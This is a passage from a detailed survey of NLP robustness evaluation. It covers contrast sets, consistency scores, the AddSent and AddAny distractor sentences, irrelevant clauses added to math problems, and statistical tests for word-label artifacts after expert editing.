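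Some of the edits made the task harder. Quoref's editors replaced names with less common ones and put extra sentences between a pronoun and the person it referred to. DROP's editors often added a step of reasoning, although the paper advises against using contrast sets to introduce new challenges. But in a sample of 100 edited DROP questions, the model scored higher on those with an extra step (67.5) than on those where the editor had reversed part of the meaning, for example by changing "shortest" to "longest" (53.2), or had changed the order of events (47.3). The groups are small, but the extra steps don't seem to be the main reason for the drop in the model's score.

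### What consistency adds to accuracy

Consistency is nearly always lower than accuracy, even for a model that uses no shortcuts, because the model has to answer several items correctly together. If it gets 80% of the originals and 80% of the edited texts right, and its mistakes are unrelated, it will get both right in 64% of pairs. A low consistency score is hard to interpret without a baseline like this.

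The parser's result is the most informative. If its mistakes on the original and edited sentences were unrelated, its accuracy on the two sets would give a consistency of 29.8%. The lowest possible figure is 10.7%, and the actual figure of 17.3% is near the bottom of the range. This is the expected result for a model that bases its answer on the words before the phrase, such as "demanded talks with", and keeps that answer when the rest changes. Ordinary test data would be unlikely to reveal this, because the same few words rarely recur with different endings.

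Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, turn this comparison into a score called relative consistency. For *n* pairs with *a* correct answers in total, they calculate how likely each number *c* of fully correct pairs would be if the correct answers fell at random:

P(*c* | *a*) = C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *a* − 2*c*) × 2^(*a* − 2*c*) / C(2*n*, *a*)

C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* items from *n*. The top line counts the ways to choose the fully correct pairs and then place the remaining correct answers in separate pairs, where either version may be the one answered correctly. The bottom line counts all the ways to place *a* correct answers among the 2*n* texts. Relative consistency is the probability of getting no more fully correct pairs than the model did.

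With 100 pairs, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency has a relative consistency of 93.0%. A model with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency scores higher on both measures, but its relative consistency is only 37.1%.

Johnson and Marasović applied the score to four of the ten datasets. The parser scored near 0%, while the models for PERSPECTRUM, ROPES and MC-TACO scored between 95.2% and 97.8%. The MC-TACO model scored 95.2% even though its consistency was only 8.0%, because the few answers it got right tended to come in pairs.

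A high relative consistency score is weaker evidence than a low one because the formula treats all items as equally difficult. In real data, some pairs are easy in both versions and others are hard in both. This difference by itself makes correct answers cluster and raises the score, which can hide some reliance on unchanged words. The parser's score is low despite this effect.

### Experts, crowd workers and programs

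Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write the edits themselves, because they know which skills they meant to test and may struggle to explain this to crowd workers. A later dataset, CondaQA, suggests that crowd workers can write the edits when the instructions are specific. It contains reading questions about negation, and workers edited each passage in three ways: they reworded the negation, changed what it applied to or removed it. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), models relying only on the question, the type of edit or the negation word could not solve the task. These checks are useful, but they can't rule out other shortcuts.

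Contrast sets are hard to automate because a program usually has to solve the task to determine whether an edit has changed the answer. Language models can now attempt both the editing and the checking. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) had several models write contrast sets and tested a small classifier, DistilBERT, on them. DistilBERT often did better on the sets written by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini than on the original test items, which suggests that those edited items were too easy, perhaps because the models added more obvious clues than an expert would.

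For formal problems, ordinary software can find the new answer. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) translate logic puzzles into symbols and change one relation, such as "to the right of" into "to the left of". A solver then works out whether the answer has changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash is told to revise the matching sentence with as few changes as possible, and people check a sample of the revisions. The solver guarantees the answer to the symbolic puzzle, but the revised sentence may not match the symbols.

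Gardner and colleagues also advise against consulting a model while writing the edits, except in a brief trial at the start to find out which skills are worth testing. An editor who sees a model's answers will drift toward edits that confuse that model, which makes the set less informative about other models. Contrast sets differ in this way from adversarial examples, for which an attacker looks for an edit that changes the model's answer but not the correct one. The risk of this drift is also a reason to release contrast sets together with a new dataset, before developers have built models for it. The team could not do this for its own ten contrast sets because the original datasets were already out.

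### Current models on contrast sets

Four language models from 2026 did well on edited film reviews. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested them on 2,438 pairs of IMDb reviews in which crowd workers had reversed the sentiment. The models' balanced accuracy, which gives the two labels equal weight, ranged from 91.7% to 94.8%. Gardner and colleagues took their IMDb reviews from the same collection but had experts make the edits.

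DeepSeek Flash labeled 95.5% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the edited ones correctly. If its mistakes on the two were independent, it would label both reviews correctly in 87.9% of pairs, and it did so in 87.7%. The expected and actual shares differed by at most 0.8 points for all four models. Wang and Song conclude that scoring pairs adds little to scoring the texts separately. There is also no sign that the models rely heavily on the unchanged words, which would push the actual share well below the expected one.

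The models did worst on reviews that workers had changed from negative to positive, getting 78% to 90% of these right, compared with 94% to 98% of the other texts. All four models misjudged the same 170 texts. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one. Nearly half of the 170 were negative reviews made positive, and the models' explanations often mentioned leftover complaints or sarcasm. Some of those labels may be wrong, because an edit that keeps most of a hostile review can also keep its hostility.

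A contrast set can show that a model gets the local boundary wrong, but a high score can't confirm that the model gets it right, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. No editor can write and label every nearby text, so a model may pass one set of edits and fail on the next.

Newer contrast sets do find failures. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and attach a probability to each. A program generated 7,800 items in groups, and in most groups the items differ in one decisive detail. In one pair, a product's price and shipping fee must total less than 500.84 Swedish kronor. A fee of 24.03 brings the total to 500.83, and a fee of 24.05 brings it to 500.85. Perplexity Decider gave "yes" a probability of 0.86 for the first and 0.84 for the second, so it answered "yes" to both.

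Over the whole set, Perplexity Decider answered 83.4% of items correctly but only 70.1% of groups. On pairs with yes-or-no answers, it gave "yes" a higher probability for the version where "yes" was correct 92.3% of the time, but got both answers right only 74.1% of the time. The edit often moved the probability in the right direction without changing the answer. On a subset of 1,296 items, GLM-5.3, a general language model, got 81.5% of groups right at its lowest reasoning setting and 93.5% at a higher one. The higher setting also had a larger output limit and different sampling, so reasoning may not explain the whole gain. The company StartLux made both the benchmark and the two top-ranked decision models.

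Zhuang and colleagues also checked for shortcuts. Rules that didn't use an item's content did little better than chance, as expected from the balance argument. But on one task, which asks whether an AI agent has made a valid request to a software tool, a rule that checked only the request's format got 91.7% of items right. Balancing the unchanged text doesn't stop a model from relying on just part of what changed.

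A contrast set is easier to interpret with a second kind of edit for comparison. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for 279 competition problems. Mathematically trained PhD students wrote two slightly edited versions of each problem, one simple and one hard, and both edits changed the answer. The original method still worked after the simple edit but not after the hard one. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% after simple edits and 78.5% after hard ones, so it could evidently handle a changed problem when the original method still worked. The hard edits also required more advanced mathematics, so the drop reflects both reliance on a familiar method and greater difficulty. From 20 of o1-mini's errors, Huang and colleagues estimate that about 40% came from applying a memorized approach.

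Contrast sets are also used in robotics, where resetting a scene takes a lot of work and changing an instruction takes almost none. In *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024) tested a simulated robot arm that pushes blocks around a table. When they changed "right" to "left" in one instruction, the arm kept pushing the block to the right.

The smallest label-changing edits in recent work are insertions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks. One resulting question was "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city but Madrid is a correct answer. Among questions that the models had first answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40% of the time.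 Six smaller models did so between 37% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Some of this repetition may be reasonable, since people rarely ask what is not a capital and a reader could take the "not" for a mistake. The six smaller models also repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

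## Distractor sentences added to reading passages

A tester can add a whole sentence to a reading passage without changing the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this with SQuAD, a dataset of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. For each question, the model has to find the run of words in the paragraph that answers it.

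In one example from Jia and Liang, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the passage is John Elway. They added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF Ensemble, one of the stronger models of the time, then answered "Jeff Dean". The added sentence doesn't contradict the passage, so the correct answer is still John Elway, but it is similar enough to the question to mislead a model that mainly matches words.

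### Why Jia and Liang added text instead of paraphrasing

The idea came from image classification, where a tester can add noise too faint for people to see without changing what the picture shows. The closest equivalent for text is a paraphrase, but Jia and Liang decided against it because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and paraphrasing software wasn't reliable enough. They added sentences instead, which can mean something quite different from the passage as long as they don't contradict the correct answer.

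Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, later tried both paraphrasing passages with a program and adding sentences to them, using RACE, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Annotators found 15 of 50 questions unanswerable after paraphrasing, 13 of them because key information was missing. They rejected only 1 of 50 when sentences were added. The paraphrasing program dated from 2018, so current language models may well paraphrase better.

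Jia and Liang always put the new sentence at the end of the paragraph. A new sentence at the start would displace the topic sentence, and one in the middle might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. They call the choice "somewhat arbitrary", but it mattered a great deal when they trained models on the edited paragraphs.

### How AddSent and AddAny build their insertions

The main method, AddSent, has four steps. One of Jia and Liang's examples starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

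1. A program changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If it finds nothing to replace, it leaves the paragraph alone.
2. The program chooses a fake answer of the same type as the real one. There are 26 types, each with one fixed fake answer, which here is "Central Park".
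3. About 50 grammar rules turn the changed question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the real answer.

AddSent then tries every remaining version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, picks a version at random, so it needs no access to the model.

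AddAny adds a sequence of words to the passage without regard to grammar. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries another 20 common words and every word in the question, and keeps the one that most lowers the model's expected score. It does this for up to six rounds, adding four new starting sequences after the third round, and stops once the model's answer is completely wrong. The result is usually gibberish full of words from the question. A variant called AddCommon uses only common words.

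### Scores of models and people

The scores below are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 questions and had crowd workers answer the same questions.

| | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Average of sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
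| ReasoNet Ensemble (highest on originals) | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| Mnemonic Reader Single (highest on AddSent) | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| BiDAF Ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 |
| Logistic regression (lowest throughout) | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |

People lost 13.1 points on AddSent, mostly because the score counts only the worst result among up to five versions of the paragraph. If people err on 7.4% of questions and their errors are independent, 32% of questions will get a wrong answer from at least one of five groups, even when nobody edits the paragraph. AddOneSent is a fairer comparison, and on it people lost 3.4 points while the models lost 28.8 on average.

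Jia and Liang did not run a matched control with a neutral added sentence. However, a reading-comprehension model's answer can be traced to a place in the passage, unlike a sentiment score such as those in CheckList's tests of added phrases. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely went from a correct answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the added sentences that had misled BiDAF Ensemble and found only one that could pass as an answer to the question. The drop in the models' scores is therefore good evidence that they treated a similar sentence as a relevant one.

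AddAny lowered the average score of the same four models from about 76 to 6.7, and AddCommon lowered it to 46.1. These are scores on the worst text that a long search could find for each model. The word strings that cut BiDAF Ensemble's score to 2.7 left two models of a different design at 48.8 and 51.1. Gardner and colleagues' warning about edits that drift toward one model's weaknesses applies strongly here.

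### The position of the distractor as a new cue

Jia and Liang also retrained a BiDAF model on the original data plus paragraphs with distractors that crowd workers had not corrected. Its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they then moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original model. They suggest that the retrained model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

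Every edit kept all the original words, but together the edits created an artifact, because the last sentence of an edited paragraph never contained the answer. The model probably learned to ignore a last sentence only if it looked like a distractor, since its score on unedited paragraphs fell by only 0.7 points, and some of those paragraphs presumably have the answer in their last sentence.

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, examined distractor position and fake answers separately. They counted how many sentences separated the answer sentence from the start and end of each paragraph. Adding a distractor at either end moves every answer one sentence further from that end. When they inserted distractors at random positions, the distributions of both distances stayed almost the same as in the original data.

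Their method, AddSentDiverse, therefore inserts the distractor at a random position. It also draws the fake answer from all answers of the same type in the training data, so that a model can't identify the distractor by a repeated name. They trained a newer model with each kind of distractor, using edited paragraphs for 20% of the training data. The table shows the model's F1 scores.

| Distractors in training | No distractor | Last | First | Random position | First, with new fake answers |
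|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Moving the distractor from the end of the passage to the start lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. The model evidently relied more on the distractor's position than on the fake answers. Neither change made much difference to the model trained on AddSentDiverse.

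Wang and Bansal also trained a model with distractors only in the middle of the passage. It scored 74.7 when the test distractor came last and 74.3 when it came first, nearly as high as the model trained with randomly placed distractors. But neither test put a distractor in the middle, so they could not have shown whether the model had learned to ignore middle sentences.

Distractors inserted at random positions can still contain other cues. For RACE, Si and colleagues joined an altered question to one of the wrong options and inserted the result at a random position, twice per passage. Training on such data raised RoBERTa's score on these passages from 62.3% to 88.0%. The retrained model scored lower on the original passages, at 82.1%, which suggests that the distractors had begun to help it.

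To find out what the retrained model had learned, Si and colleagues inserted the unaltered question with the correct option into the passage. This should make the task easier, and the original RoBERTa scored 95.8%. The retrained model scored 19.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It had apparently learned to reject any option that appeared in a sentence resembling the question.

Wang and Bansal did not run this test on their model. SQuAD gives some protection against the same shortcut, because the sentence with the real answer usually resembles the question too. A model that rejected every sentence resembling the question would do badly on the unedited paragraphs, where the AddSentDiverse model scored 83.5. In RACE, the correct option seldom appears word for word in the passage, so its original training data do little to discourage the shortcut.

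### Phrases added to inference examples

In natural language inference, adding an unrelated sentence can change the right answer, since a hypothesis that makes an extra claim may no longer follow from its premise. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* by adding statements that are always true, which leave the logical relation unchanged whether they are added to the premise or the hypothesis.

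One of these phrases is "and false is not true". Crowd workers often write contradictions by adding a negation, so the "not" in this phrase may act as a cue for contradiction. The table gives the average accuracy of six models on examples from the genres they were trained on.

| Added text | Place | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 70.5 |
| "and true is true" | End of hypothesis | 53.3 |
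| "and false is not true" | End of hypothesis | 47.2 |
| "and true is true", five times | End of premise | 52.8 |

The negation phrase lowered accuracy by 23.3 points. The phrase "and true is true", which contains no negation, lowered it by 17.2 points in the same place. This rough matched control suggests that about three quarters of the first drop had nothing to do with negation. The other 6.1 points could come from "not" or from the other differences between the phrases, so the drop doesn't prove that the models relied on "not".

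The errors also suggest that negation was not the cause. Naik and colleagues found that after the negation phrase was added, the models wrongly predicted "neutral" more often, but not "contradiction". This was probably because the added words made the hypothesis less similar to the premise, an off-target change that even a four-word insertion can make. For InferSent, one of the six models, false neutrals rose from 34.7% of errors on the original examples to 86.3% after "and true is true" was added. People did much better, agreeing with the label for 91% of the examples with that phrase.

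Retraining again helped a model only with the phrase used in training. After training on examples with "and false is not true", a simple baseline model improved from 51.4% to 68.9% on examples with that phrase. When Naik and colleagues tested it with "green is not red" instead, it scored 49.0%.

### Perturbations that models detect easily

The retrained models did well when they could recognize the edit. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, found that ease of detection also matters for models that have never trained on the edit. They measured how easily a model learns to detect a perturbation, which they call its learnability, in three steps:

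1. They gave each text a random label, 0 or 1, so that nothing in the original texts could predict it.
2. They perturbed a share of the training texts labeled 1 and trained the model to predict the labels.
3. They compared the model's accuracy on test texts labeled 1 with and without the perturbation. A large difference means that the model had learned to use the perturbation as a cue.

They repeated this with shares from 0.1% to 100% and combined the results into one score. Separately, they trained models on the real labels of unperturbed texts and measured how much perturbing the test texts changed accuracy.

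The experiment tested four models on eight kinds of noise, such as typos, shuffled words and letters replaced by digits. The more learnable a perturbation was for a model, the more it tended to reduce the model's accuracy. The rank correlation between learnability and robustness was −0.64 on IMDb film reviews, −0.82 on Yelp reviews and −0.70 on Quora question pairs.

Zhang and colleagues say they have not established that the relationship is causal. The two factors could have a common cause. For example, replacing letters with digits splits words into unfamiliar tokens, which makes the edit easy to notice and also removes information the model needs. They also did not test inserted sentences, so applying the result to distractors is speculative.

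They also found that the more learnable a perturbation was, the more training on perturbed texts helped, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. But they measured the improvement on the same perturbation they had used in training. Jia and Liang's retrained model also improved on the perturbation it was trained on.

### Irrelevant clauses in mathematics problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics, into templates whose names and numbers could vary, and generated 50 versions of each. In a test called GSM-NoOp, they added distractor clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer.

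In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Across the test, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview and from 79.1% to 22.3% for Gemma-2-9B.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training problems contained only the information needed to solve them. If so, using every number usually gives the right answer, and the added clause exposes reliance on this spurious correlation. Mirzadeh and colleagues also conclude that the models do not genuinely reason, but that doesn't follow if a model has a sensible reason to think the clause matters.

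Some of the added clauses give a model a reason to change its answer. One problem asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. The clause is part of the question and begins with "if", so a reader could fairly take it as a condition. Jia and Liang added their distractors to the passage and left the question unchanged.

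Another problem asks what Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". This is a better test, because the problem states that the listed prices are current. The kiwi clause is better still, since small kiwis still count toward the total. Mirzadeh and colleagues don't report testing how often people make the same mistakes, so it's hard to know how much of the drop comes from clauses like the one about donations.

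*DIMSUM* (2025) offers limited evidence that judging relevance is the hard part. When the prompt included an outline that marked the kiwi clause as background, every Llama model tested solved the problem, including the old Llama 2 13B. This is a single example, and the outline reveals that the clause doesn't matter.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) adds the controls that the original test lacked. Qu and Gomes made a new dataset because the GSM-NoOp data were never released. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person chose one that was plausible but didn't affect the answer. For comparison, they also wrote neutral clauses of the same length, with and without the same numbers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models worked step by step.

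| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, without numbers | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Neutral, with the same numbers | −5.2 | −7.6 | −2.1 |
| Seemingly relevant | −17.1 | −30.3 | −15.6 |

Added length made almost no difference. A number in a neutral clause caused 13% to 30% of the full drop, depending on the model, so most of the drop came from what the clause appeared to mean. The controls can't settle the objection about relevance, though, because a clause that readers could reasonably take as relevant would also cause a larger drop than a neutral one.

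Gemma-2-9B lost 30.3 points in Qu and Gomes's test and 56.8 in the original test by Mirzadeh and colleagues. The two tests added different clauses, and only the original test showed the model solved problems first, eight in total. The size of the drop therefore depends on choices such as the added clause and the prompt.

Qu and Gomes also traced the failures in Llama-3.3-70B to the layers that determine which operations to perform. When they doubled the output of 134 attention heads (components that carry information between words) in those layers, the model solved 51% of the problems that the added clause had made it fail. Doubling the output of a similar number of random heads elsewhere led it to solve 19%. This fits the view that the model builds the irrelevant number into its plan rather than simply making an arithmetic mistake.

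*GSM-Symbolic* also claims that accuracy falls when only the names and numbers in a problem change. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. Their result applies only to these name and number changes, not to the much larger drops on GSM-NoOp. Those drops, like the ones Qu and Gomes found, come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about current models.

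*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong about frontier models of 2026, addresses the objection that distractors may be relevant by checking each one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distractor for each of 1,000 problems, 945 of which were usable. Opus and GPT-5.5 then labeled each distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant, and the post used GPT-5.5's labels to choose which problems to keep in the test.

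This should remove clauses like the one about donations, but it may also make the test too easy. If GPT-5.5 wrongly treats an irrelevant clause as relevant, the filter discards the problem, which may be just the kind that would mislead GPT-5.5 and similar models. Having people solve the problems, as Jia and Liang did with their reading passages, would avoid this.

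## Edited BoolQ questions and IMDb reviews: counting the artifacts that editing leaves

Jia and Liang's distractors became a cue only across a whole training set, so a reader could not have found it in any single paragraph. Small expert edits could have the same problem. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues provide a statistical test for such cues and a theory of which edits should pass it. They applied both to two of the 2020 contrast sets, the BoolQ questions and the IMDb reviews. Almost no artifacts remained in the edited questions, but the edited reviews had about as many as the originals. Gardner and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the edits changed the correct answer.

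### Tasks in which no single word predicts the label

Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if it meets their strict condition that no single word carries information about the label.

Their model of the biased writer is rejection sampling. If an example pairs a given word with the negative label, the writer discards it with probability *r*. Suppose 200 examples contain "amazing" and half of those are positive. At *r* = 0.5, the writer keeps all 100 positive examples and about 50 of the negative ones, so about 67% of the remaining examples are positive, matching the formula 1/(2 − *r*).

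The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer the discard rate from the share of positive texts. If 60% of the texts with a word are positive, the writer has in effect discarded a third of the negative ones. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the results look as if people wrote this way, not that they do.

### Telling a habit from chance

A word can also lean toward one label by luck, especially if it is rare. The test therefore takes the number of occurrences into account:

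*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed share of a label among the word's occurrences, *p*₀ is the share expected without artifacts, and *n* is the number of occurrences. If 60% of a word's occurrences have the same label on a two-label task, *z* is 1 after 25 occurrences, 2 after 100 and 10 after 2,500.

Collecting more data from the same writers leaves the share at 60% but raises *z*, which grows with the square root of *n*, so more artifacts are detectable in a larger dataset. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer artifacts in a random 24% of SNLI than in the full dataset, although the writers' habits were the same in both. Hiring more writers can cancel out personal habits, but not those that come from shared instructions or common usage.

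SNLI has three labels, so each label's expected share is one third. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at a significance level of 1%, which they divided by the number of words to limit false alarms. A word then needs a *z* of about 5. For a word that occurs 100 times, one label must have a share of about 57%, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough. The test therefore picks up common words that only slightly favor one label, which a ranking by share alone would miss. The words with the strongest evidence for the neutral label are "for" and "to", and for entailment it is "there".

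Gardner and colleagues tested whether models learn these slight correlations by giving them one-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest. ALBERT, a small language model trained on SNLI, gave the label a higher probability when the word had a high *z*. The difference was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa, trained on an inference dataset about a hundredth of the size, it was 2.2 points. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how a model treats the word in a sentence.

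The test also suggests a reason for the parser's very low consistency on its contrast set. For each pair of verb and preposition, the team counted how often the phrase belonged to the verb or to the noun in part of the parser's training data. Many of the pairs that also occur in the contrast set were above or close to the significance threshold, so the parser may have learned a usual answer for each pair. However, the test also flags pairs that lean strongly one way because of how English works, not because of writers' habits. For example, a phrase starting with "of" almost never belongs to the verb "have".

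### Edit sensitivity and Proposition 1

The edit sensitivity of a word, *s*, is the probability that an edit changed the label, counted over the edited texts that contain the word. Take a word that the editors leave alone, such as "film", and suppose that a share *p* of the original reviews containing it are positive. After editing, the positive reviews are the ones that stayed positive and the ones that used to be negative. If the edits change positive and negative labels equally often, the new share is

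*p′* = (1 − *s*)*p* + *s*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.6, the new share is 0.5 if half the edits change the label, about 0.51 at a sensitivity of 0.429, and 0.4 if every edit changes the label. In the last case, "film" predicts the label as well as it did before, but in the opposite direction.

Proposition 1 extends this to words that editors add or remove. It uses a second quantity, *e*, the probability that a word found in an edited text was missing from the original. The result can be rearranged as

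*p′* − ½ = (*p* − ½)(1 − *e*)(1 − 2*s*)

The word stops predicting the label only if one of the three factors is zero:

- *p* = ½, so the original data had no artifact to begin with (*r* = 0).
- *e* = 1, so the editors added the word to every edited text that contains it.
- *s* = ½, so half the edits changed the label.

Editors can't control the original data, and Gardner and colleagues consider *e* = 1 nonsensical for language because editors would have to add each word wherever it was missing. The remaining option is to change the label half the time.

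The formula also shows why keeping edits small is not enough. A small edit leaves most words unchanged, so *e* is close to zero for them and nearly all of the original lean remains unless *s* is close to one half. A rewrite replaces more words and would weaken the original leans, but it can also introduce more of the rewriter's own habits, which the formula does not account for.

### What the counts showed

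In Gardner and colleagues' contrast-set paper, the experts edited BoolQ questions so that some answers changed and others stayed the same, but on IMDb their task was to reverse the sentiment of every review. One BoolQ edit changed "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?" to ask whether he ever played in one.

| | BoolQ | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Median edit sensitivity | 0.429 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.348 | 1.00 |
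| Standard deviation across words | 0.274 | 0 |
| Artifacts in the originals | many words lean toward "yes" | many words |
| Artifacts in the edited texts | almost none | no clear difference |

Both results fit the proposition. At the median BoolQ sensitivity, a 60% lean shrinks to 51%. On IMDb it becomes 40%, which is as far from an even split as 60% is.

The edited BoolQ questions may contain more artifacts than the test found. The mean sensitivity is well below the median and the spread is wide, so some words must have had a sensitivity close to zero and kept most of their association with one answer. The test can miss such words because the edited set has only 339 short questions. Even without a correction for the number of words tested, a word that occurs 30 times needs a "yes" share of 71% to count as an artifact at the 1% level. If the comparison used more original questions than edited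 ones, some of the apparent improvement comes from the lower statistical power of the smaller set.

The balance of answers also affects the number of artifacts. If 60% of a dataset's answers are "yes", about 60% of the examples containing a word like "the" will have that answer, and a test that expects 50% can count the word as an artifact. The words in the original BoolQ lean toward "yes", as they would if the dataset had more "yes" answers than "no" answers. If so, editing that evened out the answers would remove many artifacts without targeting particular words.

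IMDb reviews are much longer than BoolQ questions, so common words occur more often in them and the test can detect weaker correlations between a word and a label. Because the datasets differ in so many ways, comparing them can illustrate the effect of edit sensitivity but can't isolate it. A better experiment would have the same editors work on the same texts and vary only how often their edits change the label.

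### Edited texts with and without the originals

Changing the label every time is ideal for balanced pairs, in which each unchanged word appears once under each label. It seems like a mistake by this measure because Gardner and colleagues counted only the edited texts. A tester who also scores the originals should count artifacts across both sets.

The same formula gives the combined share. For an unedited word with an original share of 60%, it works out as follows.

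| Edit sensitivity | Edited texts alone | With originals, one edit each | With originals, five edits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.429 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

With *k* edits per original, the combined set balances when *s* = ½ + 1/(2*k*). IMDb has one edit per review, so it balances at *s* = 1, where every edit changes the label, as the experts' edits did. BoolQ has almost five edits per original, so the best value of *s* is about 0.6, somewhat above the measured median.

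The advice to change the label half the time therefore applies to edited texts used by themselves, for example as a separate test set or extra training data. In a label-preserving test, *s* is zero and every unedited word keeps its full lean. This does little harm if the tester compares the model's answers on the original and edited texts, because the unedited words appear in both.

### Where the independence assumptions fail

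Proposition 1 assumes that the words, the changes to them and the changes of label are all independent of one another. Gardner and colleagues say that no human editing of real language meets this assumption, and they treat the result as a guideline.

The assumption fails if, for example, no original review contains "perfect" and an editor adds it to 50 reviews while making them positive. The editor supplied the word every time, so *e* = 1 and the proposition predicts an even split, but all 50 reviews are positive. The edits have created an artifact that the original data didn't have.

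Something similar must happen in the IMDb set. An editor who reverses a review replaces words like "bad" with words like "hilarious", so words of praise still correlate with the positive label after editing, while the correlations of unedited words reverse. The artifact total includes both kinds of words without separating them.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that editors change the label about half the time, independently of which words they edit, and check the counts as they work. Checking the counts is probably the most useful part, since it doesn't depend on the independence assumptions.

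Single-word counts can still miss shortcuts that depend on combinations of words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with a tiny training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once under each label, so the set has no single-word artifacts. But a model can still memorize the pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will misjudge "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would remove that shortcut but leave nothing to learn in this example, because the pairs are the whole text.

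*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) extends the counting by applying the *z*-test to word pairs, hypothesis length and the overlap between premise and hypothesis. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) instead trains simple classifiers on single words and word pairs. These classifiers can combine many weak cues.

### Eisenstein's objection

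Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions whether correlations between words and labels are the right thing to count. A robustness test depends on whether changing a word should change the label, and he shows that this can be true of a word that doesn't correlate with the label and false of one that does.

He uses a toy grammar, a set of rules that generates sentences with fixed probabilities. Each sentence names a food, says that it "was" or "was not" something, and ends with an adjective. The sentiment depends only on the negation and the adjective. Three numbers control how often the parts occur together:

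- *α* sets how strongly pizza goes with positive sentences and sushi with negative ones. The share of pizza sentences that are positive is (1 + *α*)/2.
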